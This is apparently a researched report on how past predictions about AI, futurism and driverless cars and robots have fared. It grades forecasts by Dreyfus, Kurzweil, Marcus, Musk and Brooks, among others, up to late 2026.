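After Deep Blue's victory, a *New York Times* reporter wrote about why people would long remain the champions at Go. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, told the reporter that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans, "maybe even longer". AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go master Lee Sedol 19 years later, in March 2016. Hut had hedged his estimate with "may", but it was still 81 years too long. "I was way off, clearly," he told the same reporter for a second essay, which appeared in the Deccan Herald.

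Levy was wrong about Go too. He had correctly said that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, but after that he repeatedly said that programs wouldn't reach world-champion level until about 2035. He had a good reason to expect slow progress, because strong players often can't explain why one position is better than another and say only that it has "better shape". He asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they couldn't get this knowledge from the players.

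AlphaGo learned from millions of moves in recorded games and then from playing against itself. Levy had wrongly assumed, as Dreyfus had, that an expert's skill has to be put into words before a machine can use it.

Neither predicting close to the event nor believing in powerful AI helped much. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that in January 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0, two veteran game programmers, Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, still expected Lee to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, wrote in a 2017 Econlib comment that he had lost several thousand dollars betting against AlphaGo.

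### Caplan's exams

In January 2023, just after giving ChatGPT a D on a labor economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies are grossly overpromised and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029.

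Less than three months later, GPT-4 took the same labor exam and scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan writes in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data. But his later post *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on a fresh exam, where 50 was enough for an A.

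The bet remains open. Caplan didn't concede, but gave himself only a 10 to 15% chance of winning, by luck. Barnett, who graded GPT-4 himself, was also cautious. He wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the model had not earned its A by a huge margin and that he wasn't yet sure it could win the bet.

A reader had already pointed out in the comments under Caplan's first post that someone who always goes by the base rate will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters. The base rate was also the wrong one for this bet, because it described how often inventions disappoint, while the bet was about exam marks, which were rising quickly.

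Barnett had made a similar error himself. In 2022 he and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, offered even odds that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by the start of 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad exam for language models. On the prediction market Manifold, their chance of winning fell to 8% in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Barnett said he lost because he had ignored the trends.

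### Gary Marcus in both directions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, has a mixed record of public predictions. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against it. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, rates Musk's claim "mostly false" but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Marcus was right, and other optimistic forecasts in the review also did badly. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025.

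Marcus did worse the following year, when he called former Google chief Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Marcus's best-known essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (2022), can't be scored because its title claim has no date and there is no agreed measure of a wall.

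His most useful prediction is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a post of December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A task counts even if no system has done it yet, as long as it is feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten separate specialized systems wouldn't count. A panel of judges will decide, so the last column below is only an estimate.

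| Task | Who can do it now | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes | Ordinary adults | Uncertain: plot questions look feasible, but knowing when to laugh is hard to test |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | Ordinary adults | Probably feasible |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Ordinary adults | Probably feasible |
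| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adults | Uncertain: feasible for some games, but "almost any" is a lot |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | Probably feasible if the system looks up every case |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Experts | Uncertain: the length is no longer a problem, but "bug-free" is |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | The very best | Not yet |
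| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | The very best | Not yet |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | The very best | Uncertain: a strong case in mathematics, a weaker one elsewhere |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | The very best | Probably feasible, but the agreed test is 20 papers out of 20 |

Brundage can fail two tasks and still win, and the two he seems likely to fail are the books and the screenplays. He would then need all four of the uncertain ones. If each had a 75% chance and they were independent, he would get all four about 32% of the time. They aren't independent, because judges who read one task generously will probably read the others the same way. His chances may therefore be somewhat better. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put them at 17%.

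Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage pays $20,000. Brundage therefore needs to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile, whereas Marcus only needs to think that Brundage's chance is below 91%. Readers can't infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds, and the post includes a warning against doing so. In 2025 Marcus made a sharper claim, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Nobody has judged it formally, but only four look probable even now, so it counts as true.

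### Which arguments failed?

Skeptics made three main arguments: that a task needs real understanding, that current methods cannot do it, or only that no machine has done it so far. The table sorts the claims by argument, where there is a record of one.

| Claim | Made | Argument | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital computers won't get far with chess or translation (Dreyfus) | 1965 | Understanding | False |
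| No unbeatable chess program without general intelligence (Hofstadter) | 1979 | Understanding | False |
| A hundred years for Go (Hut) | 1997 | Understanding | Early, 81 years |
| No computer chess champion by 1967 (Dreyfus, implied) | 1965 | Methods | True |
| No Go program beats a professional in a match by 1994 (Levy) | Before 1994 | Methods | True |
| World-champion Go in about 2035 (Levy) | After 1994 | Methods | Early, 19 years |
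| AI not smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Marcus) | 2024 | Methods | True |
| No more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 (Marcus) | 2025 | Methods | True |
| Rapid progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" (Marcus) | 2025 | Methods | False |
| Fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 (Marcus) | 2024 | Methods | Still open |
| No program beats Levy within ten years (Levy) | 1968 | Not so far | True |
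| No program beats Levy within five more years (Levy) | About 1979 | Not so far | True |
| Many years before computers challenge the best at chess (McDermott) | 1996 | Not so far | False |
| At most one listed milestone by 2026 (Barnett and Besiroglu) | 2022 | Not so far | False |
| No AI gets five As out of six by January 2029 (Caplan) | 2023 | Not so far | Still open |
| No computer beats the chess champion before 2010 (Kasparov) | 1996 | Not recorded | False |
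| AlphaGo won't beat Lee Sedol (Schaeffer, Fotland, Yudkowsky) | 2016 | Not recorded | False |

None of the three claims based on understanding were right, compared with four of the six based on current methods and two of the four based on the record so far. The groups are small, and Marcus made half of the scored claims about methods.

The comparison is also unfair to the first group because none of its three claims could have come true by now. Two had no date, and the third runs until 2097. Papert's Aunt Agatha believed that machines can't be like her because they don't love or make jokes. The table omits her claim because nobody can say when it would have come true.

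Still, the argument is flawed regardless of dates, because it assumes that a machine must do a task the way people do, which turned out to be wrong in chess and Go. Some people made a similar argument that nobody could automate driving. An argument about current methods is safer because it can be true for years, until someone finds another method. It is therefore a good basis for a forecast with a short deadline but a poor one for a forecast about 2035.

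### "That isn't what we meant"

Skeptics often reply that a machine has passed the test without having the ability they meant. Some, including IBM, gave this reply soon after Deep Blue's victory. According to the essay *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, IBM was keen to say that Kasparov played with insight and imagination while its machine just generated billions of possibilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, appearing on television with Dreyfus, accused the skeptics of moving the goalposts.

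Whether the accusation is fair depends on what they had said beforehand. The *Times* reporter wrote in 1997 that defeating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". In 2016 he wrote that this no longer seemed so true. He dropped his own test once a machine passed it, so he did move the target, though openly. He may also have been right to change his mind. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo couldn't play even a similar game with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where people need a few. Researchers could test her objection, unlike the objection that "it doesn't really understand".

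Hofstadter handled his failed prediction better. In 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He gave up his claim about chess but kept his view of thought. A skeptic can reasonably do this, as long as the original prediction still counts as a miss.

Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If Brundage wins, Marcus can dispute a judge's ruling on a particular screenplay, but he can't say that the tasks were beside the point. If Brundage loses because no AI wrote a Pulitzer-caliber book, optimists may object that the tasks require more than human-level AI. One reader already made this objection in a comment under the post, noting that hardly any people can write such a book either.

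## How accurate were well-known futurists, and why do graders disagree?

Ray Kurzweil rated 86% of his own predictions as correct or essentially correct, while Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several futurists in 2022, rated only 7% as correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Luu graded 59 of Kurzweil's predictions and found 4 that were correct.

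### How one man scored 86% and 7%

Kurzweil and Luu graded different lists. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had repeated the 86% in an article and cited a Wikipedia page of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu graded the predictions on that page. More than half of them were for 2019, a year Kurzweil's own score doesn't cover. The page also left out at least one successful prediction, which Kurzweil made in a book he wrote in the 1980s, that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998 (Luu gives the date as 2000). Deep Blue did so in 1997. The page left out failed predictions too, such as that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019.

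Kurzweil's list is more likely to be complete, since he says it contains every prediction for 2009 in the book. But it therefore includes predictions that few people in 1999 would have disputed, such as that portable computers would become "dramatically lighter and thinner" within ten years. It also isn't obvious how many predictions a book contains. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier self-assessment in which he found 108 in the same book and counted 102 (94%) as correct or essentially correct.

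Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he thought it would probably come true within a year or two. He defends the category with his bet against Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one first passes in 2033, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his vision will still have been the right one, because his critics expect him to be wrong by decades or centuries. This is a reasonable defense of his general outlook but a weak one of a forecast for 2009, particularly as he says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

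The category adds only 8 percentage points. Kurzweil's generous reading of vague claims matters much more. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. His evidence that computers were "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" included a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He argued that his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye only required some to exist. Luu rejected a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so limited use ten years later couldn't count as a success.

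Luu's grading was about as strict as Kurzweil's was generous. If a prediction joined two claims with "and", Luu failed it if either claim was wrong. He also didn't grade predictions that something "may" happen, because they are true whether or not it happens.

### What volunteers made of the same book

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers through two online forums to grade them. The volunteers graded as many statements as they liked, in random order, on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Of their grades, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded the same statements, and 30% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true" and 57% were "false" or "weakly false".

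In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told both groups to allow two extra years, so lateness can't explain why their scores were so far below Kurzweil's own. He also told them not to penalize trivial predictions, not to give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt, and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. Both groups graded the same book for the same target year as Kurzweil did, so the drop from 86% to 42% or 30% comes mostly from how people read the claims. The further drop to Luu's 7% comes from his stricter rule and from the predictions for 2019.

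How the text is divided into predictions also affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One of his graders marked the first false and the second true, but complained that the second was trivial. With those marks, Kurzweil scores 50% on this passage if it counts as two predictions and 0% if it counts as one.

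Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Armstrong thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, he replied that his comparison was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to work out a base rate.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate over twenty years than over ten. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), notes that 52% of the grades were "false", and "false" and "weakly false" together outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" by almost three to one.

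People using the same grades disagreed about how many of the 105 statements were true. About 12% of all the grades were "true", which is roughly the hit rate that a typical volunteer would have given Kurzweil. Luu calls this figure nonsensical because volunteers could skip statements, but most graded all 105, and Armstrong found that leaving out those who hadn't made no difference. Luu averaged the grades for each statement and found that only 3 statements rounded to "true". This method requires graders to be nearly unanimous. If eight of ten graders choose "true" (1 point) and two choose "false" (5 points), the average is 1.8, and the statement counts only as "weakly true". Counting each statement by its most common grade gives 14 true statements.

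### Three AI predictions, marked twice

The table shows the marks three of Kurzweil's AI predictions get under two rules. The strict rule requires every part of the prediction to be true, as written, by the predicted date. The lenient rule requires only that the main idea came true within a few years of that date. The last column uses the marks from the start of this report.

| Prediction | Due | Strict | Lenient | Mark in December 2026 |
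|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating telephones are commonly used | 2009 | Miss | Hit | Late, up to 10 years |
| Neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use | 2019 | Miss | Hit | False |
| Virtual artists emerge in all fields of the arts | 2019 | Miss | Hit | Late, about 4 years |

Kurzweil admits that nobody could buy a translating telephone at the start of June 2009, but several apps for spoken translation were on sale by December, and he considered that enough to fulfill his prediction. Luu thought the technology was basically hopeless in 2010. But Luu accepted a separate prediction that people would routinely use translating machines in conversation by 2019, so by his grading, translating telephones arrived at most ten years late.

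The second prediction fails because of its claim about genetic algorithms, programs that improve by imitating natural selection. Neural nets were certainly in wide use by 2019. Interest in them surged only from 2012, and a reader commented under Armstrong's post that people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. Under the strict rule, Kurzweil gets no credit for what may be his best forecast about AI. Luu wrote that the prediction about virtual artists was perhaps technically true in 2019 but not even close in spirit. Programs that produce pictures, songs and film clips on request have since become common.

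Kurzweil scores 0 out of 3 or 3 out of 3 depending on the grading rule, although these predictions are borderline cases and so exaggerate the rule's effect. His prediction that household robots would be "ubiquitous and reliable" by 2019 is wrong under any sensible rule.

Since 2022, AI progress has made several of Kurzweil's failed predictions come true, though after their deadlines. One is his prediction that by 2019 people would be starting to have deep relationships with automated personalities. The improvement is confined to software. Carbon nanotube chips, which he expected to dominate computing by 2019, are still absent, as they were when Luu graded him. By 2020, the same reader under Armstrong's post had already noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software.

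Muehlhauser had a similar impression of futurists in general. In *Futurism's Track Record* he writes that they have been far better than educated opinion at judging what would become feasible, but often too optimistic about when. Kurzweil's virtual artists took about 24 years instead of the predicted 20, a much smaller error than in Simon and Newell's forecast of a chess champion. His forecast could have helped someone choosing a career in 1999, but someone who relied on the translating telephone forecast to launch a product in 2009 could have gone bankrupt.

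### Luu's futurists and the people he added

Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction work, so he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists rather than a list of his own. He dropped people, such as Stephen Hawking, who had made few predictions he could grade. Others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score. The table shows the five people to whom Luu gave a percentage based on a reasonable number of predictions.

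| Predictor | What the score covers | Score | Habit that Luu links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | About half of a 1997 book | 3% | Expecting "quantum" technology, computers and biotechnology to solve everything |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Assuming that exponential growth will continue |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | A 1998 book | 10% | Extending trends, with less exaggeration than most |
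| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% | Knowing the software industry from inside |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | His 23 settled bets | 100% | Betting against other people's rash predictions |

Luu's criticism of the futurists is most convincing where he shows that their reasoning was bad, whatever the outcome. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year each year. Luu found that the actual gain in the United States was 0.2 years. Dixon correctly expected phone calls to become very cheap, and concluded that phone companies would stop keeping track of individual calls because the records would cost too much. But a record of who called whom takes up far less data than the call itself, so anyone who understood the technology could have seen the mistake in 1998.

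The comparison with Yegge and Caplan is weaker evidence. Neither was on Wikipedia's list; Luu added them because he remembered them as accurate and all the futurists had done so badly. He acknowledges that this could bias the results, but says Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. The comparison is also uneven because Yegge was predicting his own field, mostly five to ten years ahead, while more than half of the Kurzweil predictions on Luu's list looked twenty years ahead. Luu partly answers this objection by saying that the futurists' short-range predictions were nowhere near 50% accurate either.

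Caplan tallied his perfect score himself. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Luu quotes, notes that Caplan offered odds of 1 to 100 on one of the bets and was lucky on another. In 2008, Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and he won by a month. Luu adds that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is almost certain. Caplan now expects to lose his bet about AI and his exams, which is the kind of bet where this method fails.

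Luu also praises memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders wrote in the 1990s about the coming importance of the internet. The memos gave no dates, so he couldn't score them. He attributes their quality to detailed knowledge, but points out that Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft with information just as good, said the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share.

Luu found that the other habit of accurate predictors was examining their own mistakes closely. Yegge thought people had scored his predictions too generously, but futurists are usually too generous to themselves. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, one futurist rates his own forecasts for 2025 as 66% correct and 22% "essentially correct", a total close to Kurzweil's. Self-grading can be less flattering. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018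 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and it publishes both the strict score of 48% and the score with half credit for partial hits, 57%. Luu's conclusions largely agreed with published research on forecasting skill, which he read only after finishing nearly all of the post.

### Were Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "fine"?

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, was answering people who say that nobody can predict the distant future, so forecasts of powerful AI deserve little attention. He wanted to test thoughtful people who weren't famous for being right. He remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", looked up who they were, and asked Arb Research, a small firm, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

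Arb collected about a third of the three authors' nonfiction and ignored their stories. It extracted hundreds of predictions and, with help from contractors, scored them as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Arb offered readers $5 for each cell of its data that their corrections changed. The table gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky calculated hit rates without the ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column counts them all as misses, which is too harsh on the ambiguous ones but shows how low the rates could go.

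| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Lowest hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The published totals don't separate predictions about robots and AI from those about other technology. For predictions about technology itself, rather than its effects on the economy and culture, Karnofsky's hit rates are higher: 73% for Asimov, 51% for Clarke and 41% for Heinlein. His examples include one prediction about robots. In 1949 Clarke wrote that there would be "robot explorers dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Arb marked it wrong. By 1983 only the two Viking landers had worked on Mars for any length of time, and neither could move. The total is now about ten landers and rovers, so a lenient grader might call the prediction late rather than wrong.

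Karnofsky judged the record mediocre but "fine". He found Asimov's predictions quite impressive and Heinlein's bad. He expects today's AI forecasters to do better because they put much more work into their predictions and state probabilities. He argues that people should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously even if these forecasters do only as well as Asimov.

Luu objected that Karnofsky kept counting near misses as correct. He would have refused to grade many of the predictions that Arb marked as right, including a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sports less interesting and a claim only that something "may well" happen. Luu also doubted that probabilities improve a forecast if the numbers behind them are guesses. He cited a model that Karnofsky relied on, in which the chance of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how cheap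 computing became. A wide range is to be expected, though, because the low figure is for no further improvement in computers and the high one is for unlimited free computing.

Karnofsky uses Arb's difficulty ratings to show that the hits were impressive, but the graders may have been influenced by knowing what happened, a problem neither man discusses. Hard predictions should come true less often than easy ones. Heinlein's did, at 6%, but Asimov got 48% of his difficult predictions right, slightly more than his overall rate, and Clarke got 58%, well above his. The top difficulty rating was also labeled "prescient", a word people seldom use for a prediction that failed.

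Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for "fine". Open Philanthropy had the same problem with *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Judges rated about 45% of its forecasts as accurate, but nobody had polled experts in the 1960s on the same hundred innovations, so there was nothing to compare that figure with. Even the lowest rates in the table are enough to support Karnofsky's modest claim that futurists aren't clueless, but they don't show that Asimov did better than a well-read engineer would have in 1964.

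### Grading by language model

Arb's work took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for other authors would be laborious. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, written by Jonny Spicer in early 2025, describes an attempt by the forecasting organization Sage to do part of it with language models. Spicer gave the models Asimov's article for the *Toronto Star* and asked them to extract and score its predictions about technology. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same text, while OpenAI's o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17.

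In a typical run, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found (71%), and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates and policies to reduce them, and Spicer thinks the model left them out because they were unrelated to technology. The other two were about space, and the model had probably merged them with similar predictions.

The model's scores agree with Arb's partly because Spicer adjusted his instructions a few times to bring them closer. At first, the model generally graded more harshly than Arb. A model can apply one rule to thousands of predictions, as later projects have done with forum comments, but someone still has to choose between Luu's rule and Kurzweil's.

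Spicer kept Arb's three-way scoring because he considered an objective measure such as the Brier score inappropriate for texts like these. Asimov gave no probabilities, so a grader would have to invent them. Treating his 52 clearly right or wrong predictions as certainties would give him a Brier score of 0.56, which is the share he got wrong. That is worse than the 0.25 earned by assigning 50% to every prediction, but only because the grader assumed a confidence that Asimov never expressed.

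## How have predictions about driverless cars and household and humanoid robots fared?

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that driving in traffic would be hard to automate. From about 2012, company leaders and newspapers promised that driverless cars were only a few years away. Both sides were wrong, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in 15 US cities but arrived later than most of the companies had promised and are still rare. Predictions about household robots have been less accurate, and the robot servants promised before 2000 still haven't arrived.

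### A left turn in traffic

In *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which jobs computers would take over, Levy and Murnane thought computers did best at work that people could write down as rules. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to make sense of cars, signals, storefronts and perhaps a police officer all at once.

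The evidence at the time favored optimistic predictions about driverless cars. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant traveled less than eight miles. By October 2010 Google's cars had covered 140,000 miles on public roads, though with a person ready to take over.

Levy and Murnane's claim had no date, and driverless taxis have since refuted it. They made the same mistake that Dreyfus made about chess and David Levy made about Go, because driverless cars learn much of what they do from recorded driving instead of written rules. But someone who relied on the book would have been right about ordinary streets for about sixteen years.

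### Promises with dates

The table gives some of the best-known promises, with the years overdue for those that haven't come true.

| Claim | Made | Due | Happened | Mark and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can experience driverless cars (Sergey Brin, Google) | 2012 | 2017 | 2020, near Phoenix | Late, 3 years |
| Teslas drive from highway entrance to exit with no hands on the controls (Elon Musk) | 2014 | 2015 | 2018 at the earliest | Late, at least 3 years |
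| Drivers become permanent back-seat passengers (headline in the *Guardian*) | 2015 | 2020 | No | False, 6 years |
| Ford runs a ride service with cars that have no steering wheel (Ford) | 2016 | 2021 | No | False, 5 years |
| Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides (John Zimmer, Lyft) | 2016 | 2021 | No | False, 5 years |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road (Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | No | False, 6 years |

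Brin's promise was the most accurate, and a lenient grader could call it true. In 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began giving rides to selected families around Phoenix, but with an employee at the wheel.

These promises are famous partly because they failed, but a longer list of predictions fared no better. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), reprints a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars by major executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks found that none of them had come true, even late. He uses the chart to show how strong the hype was, so it isn't a random sample. He also defines self-driving strictly, and another grader might find a few late successes.

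### Musk's record

Musk has repeatedly set dates for Tesla's self-driving plans. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla missed the date. In October 2025, according to Brooks, he said that Tesla's taxi service in Austin, then about 30 cars, would grow to 500 by the end of the year. By November he said only that the fleet would double. He also wanted the service to be in six more cities by the end of 2025, but it reached none of them.

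For *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and Travis M. searched news stories, interviews and Musk's posts for predictions by Musk whose deadlines had passed. They left out trivial claims and anything Musk could bring about just by deciding to. Of the remaining 43 predictions, 7 (16%) came true on time. For predictions about Tesla and cars, the figure was 2 out of 17 (12%).

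Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the date he has a 50% chance of meeting. That counts against the argument that he sets ambitious dates to motivate his staff or sell cars, and it implies that about half his predictions should come true on time. If each of the 17 car predictions had really had a 50% chance, and they were independent, the chance of two or fewer coming true on time would have been about 1 in 850. The true chance is higher because the predictions weren't independent (several probably relied on the same software working soon), but Musk was still badly overconfident.

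The count has limits. Journalists may report Musk's misses more eagerly than his hits, although when Greenberg and Travis M. published an early version and asked readers for predictions they had overlooked, the additions made little difference. Greenberg and Travis M. also sometimes had to infer a deadline from phrases such as "much longer". They scored only whether a prediction came true on time, so a car feature that arrived a month late counts the same as one that never arrived.

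### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest driverless taxi company in the United States. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that it operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as next. In February it was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates from September that total more than 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco.

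Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with at most a dozen cars, each with an employee aboard. Bonk (2026) noted in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August 2026 some of the Austin cars appeared to be running without an employee. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites a crowdsourced count of over 1,300 vehicles in December.

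In October Musk said the contest with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla's driverless cars had just covered 438,000 miles in Austin in one week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that these figures compare Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for the spring. Nationwide, Waymo was averaging 3.9 million driverless miles a week, seven times Tesla's best.

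The two fleets together have about 5,000 cars, or roughly one in every 50,000 cars in the United States. Driverless cars therefore have the capability the executives promised, at least in some cities and with people available to help remotely, but they haven't been deployed as widely as promised. Most of the executives were also talking about cars that families would own, and the driving software Tesla sells to private owners still requires them to supervise it.

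### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. For most events, he gave a year before which they wouldn't happen. For others, he gave a year by which they would, and there are a few he doesn't expect before 2050. Each year he has marked the predictions whose dates came up as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, without changing the original wording.

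In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been a little too optimistic. He found this ironic because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. The table shows nine of his predictions, marked by the same rule as the others in this report, with Waymo's taxis counted as driverless.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | What happened | Mark |
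|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 | True, narrowly |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo passed 10 in 2026 | True |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in an area | Not before 2032 | In San Francisco by 2024 | False, 8 years too pessimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 15 cities so far | Still open |
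| A major city reserves an area for driverless cars | Between 2027 and 2031 | No | Still open |
| A laboratory shows a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Not by mid-2026 | True |
| A laboratory shows a robot taking a package from van to hallway | Not before 2025 | Not by mid-2026 | True |
| Such delivery robots are in use | Not before 2028 | No | Still open |
| A robot gives the elderly several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No | Still open |

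Brooks was right on all four predictions whose dates have passed. His largest error in the table is the claim about taxis that stop anywhere, which doesn't count towards the hit rate because its date is still ahead.

Brooks's four out of four is less impressive than it sounds, because 32 of the 39 dates in his tables on cars and on robotics and AI are predictions that something won't happen before a certain year, which is usually a safe prediction. But the heads of the car companies, who presumably knew their own products, were publicly predicting the opposite. Someone deciding in 2018 whether to train as a taxi driver would have done much better to listen to Brooks than to them.

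Brooks predicted that a robot able to climb the steps in an ordinary home would not appear before 2026. None did, so the prediction was correct. He still called it "too optimistic" because he had hoped for one around then, and he now thinks the products he expected from 2030 may be late too.

He also lists what he missed, such as how fast SpaceX would increase Falcon 9 launches, from 46 in the rocket's first eight years to 582 in total eight years later. He had predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, building on work already published. He counts large language models as that thing, though he had no idea in 2018 what it would be and calls the date lucky. This assessment is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning, and he describes them in the same post as using the same kind of networks with many more layers.

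### Does a Waymo taxi drive itself?

Brooks doesn't accept that Waymo refuted his prediction for 2032. He agrees that its service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he described, but notes that people sometimes help the cars. He argues that in 2018 everyone took "self-driving" to mean a car that would go where it was told with no further human control.

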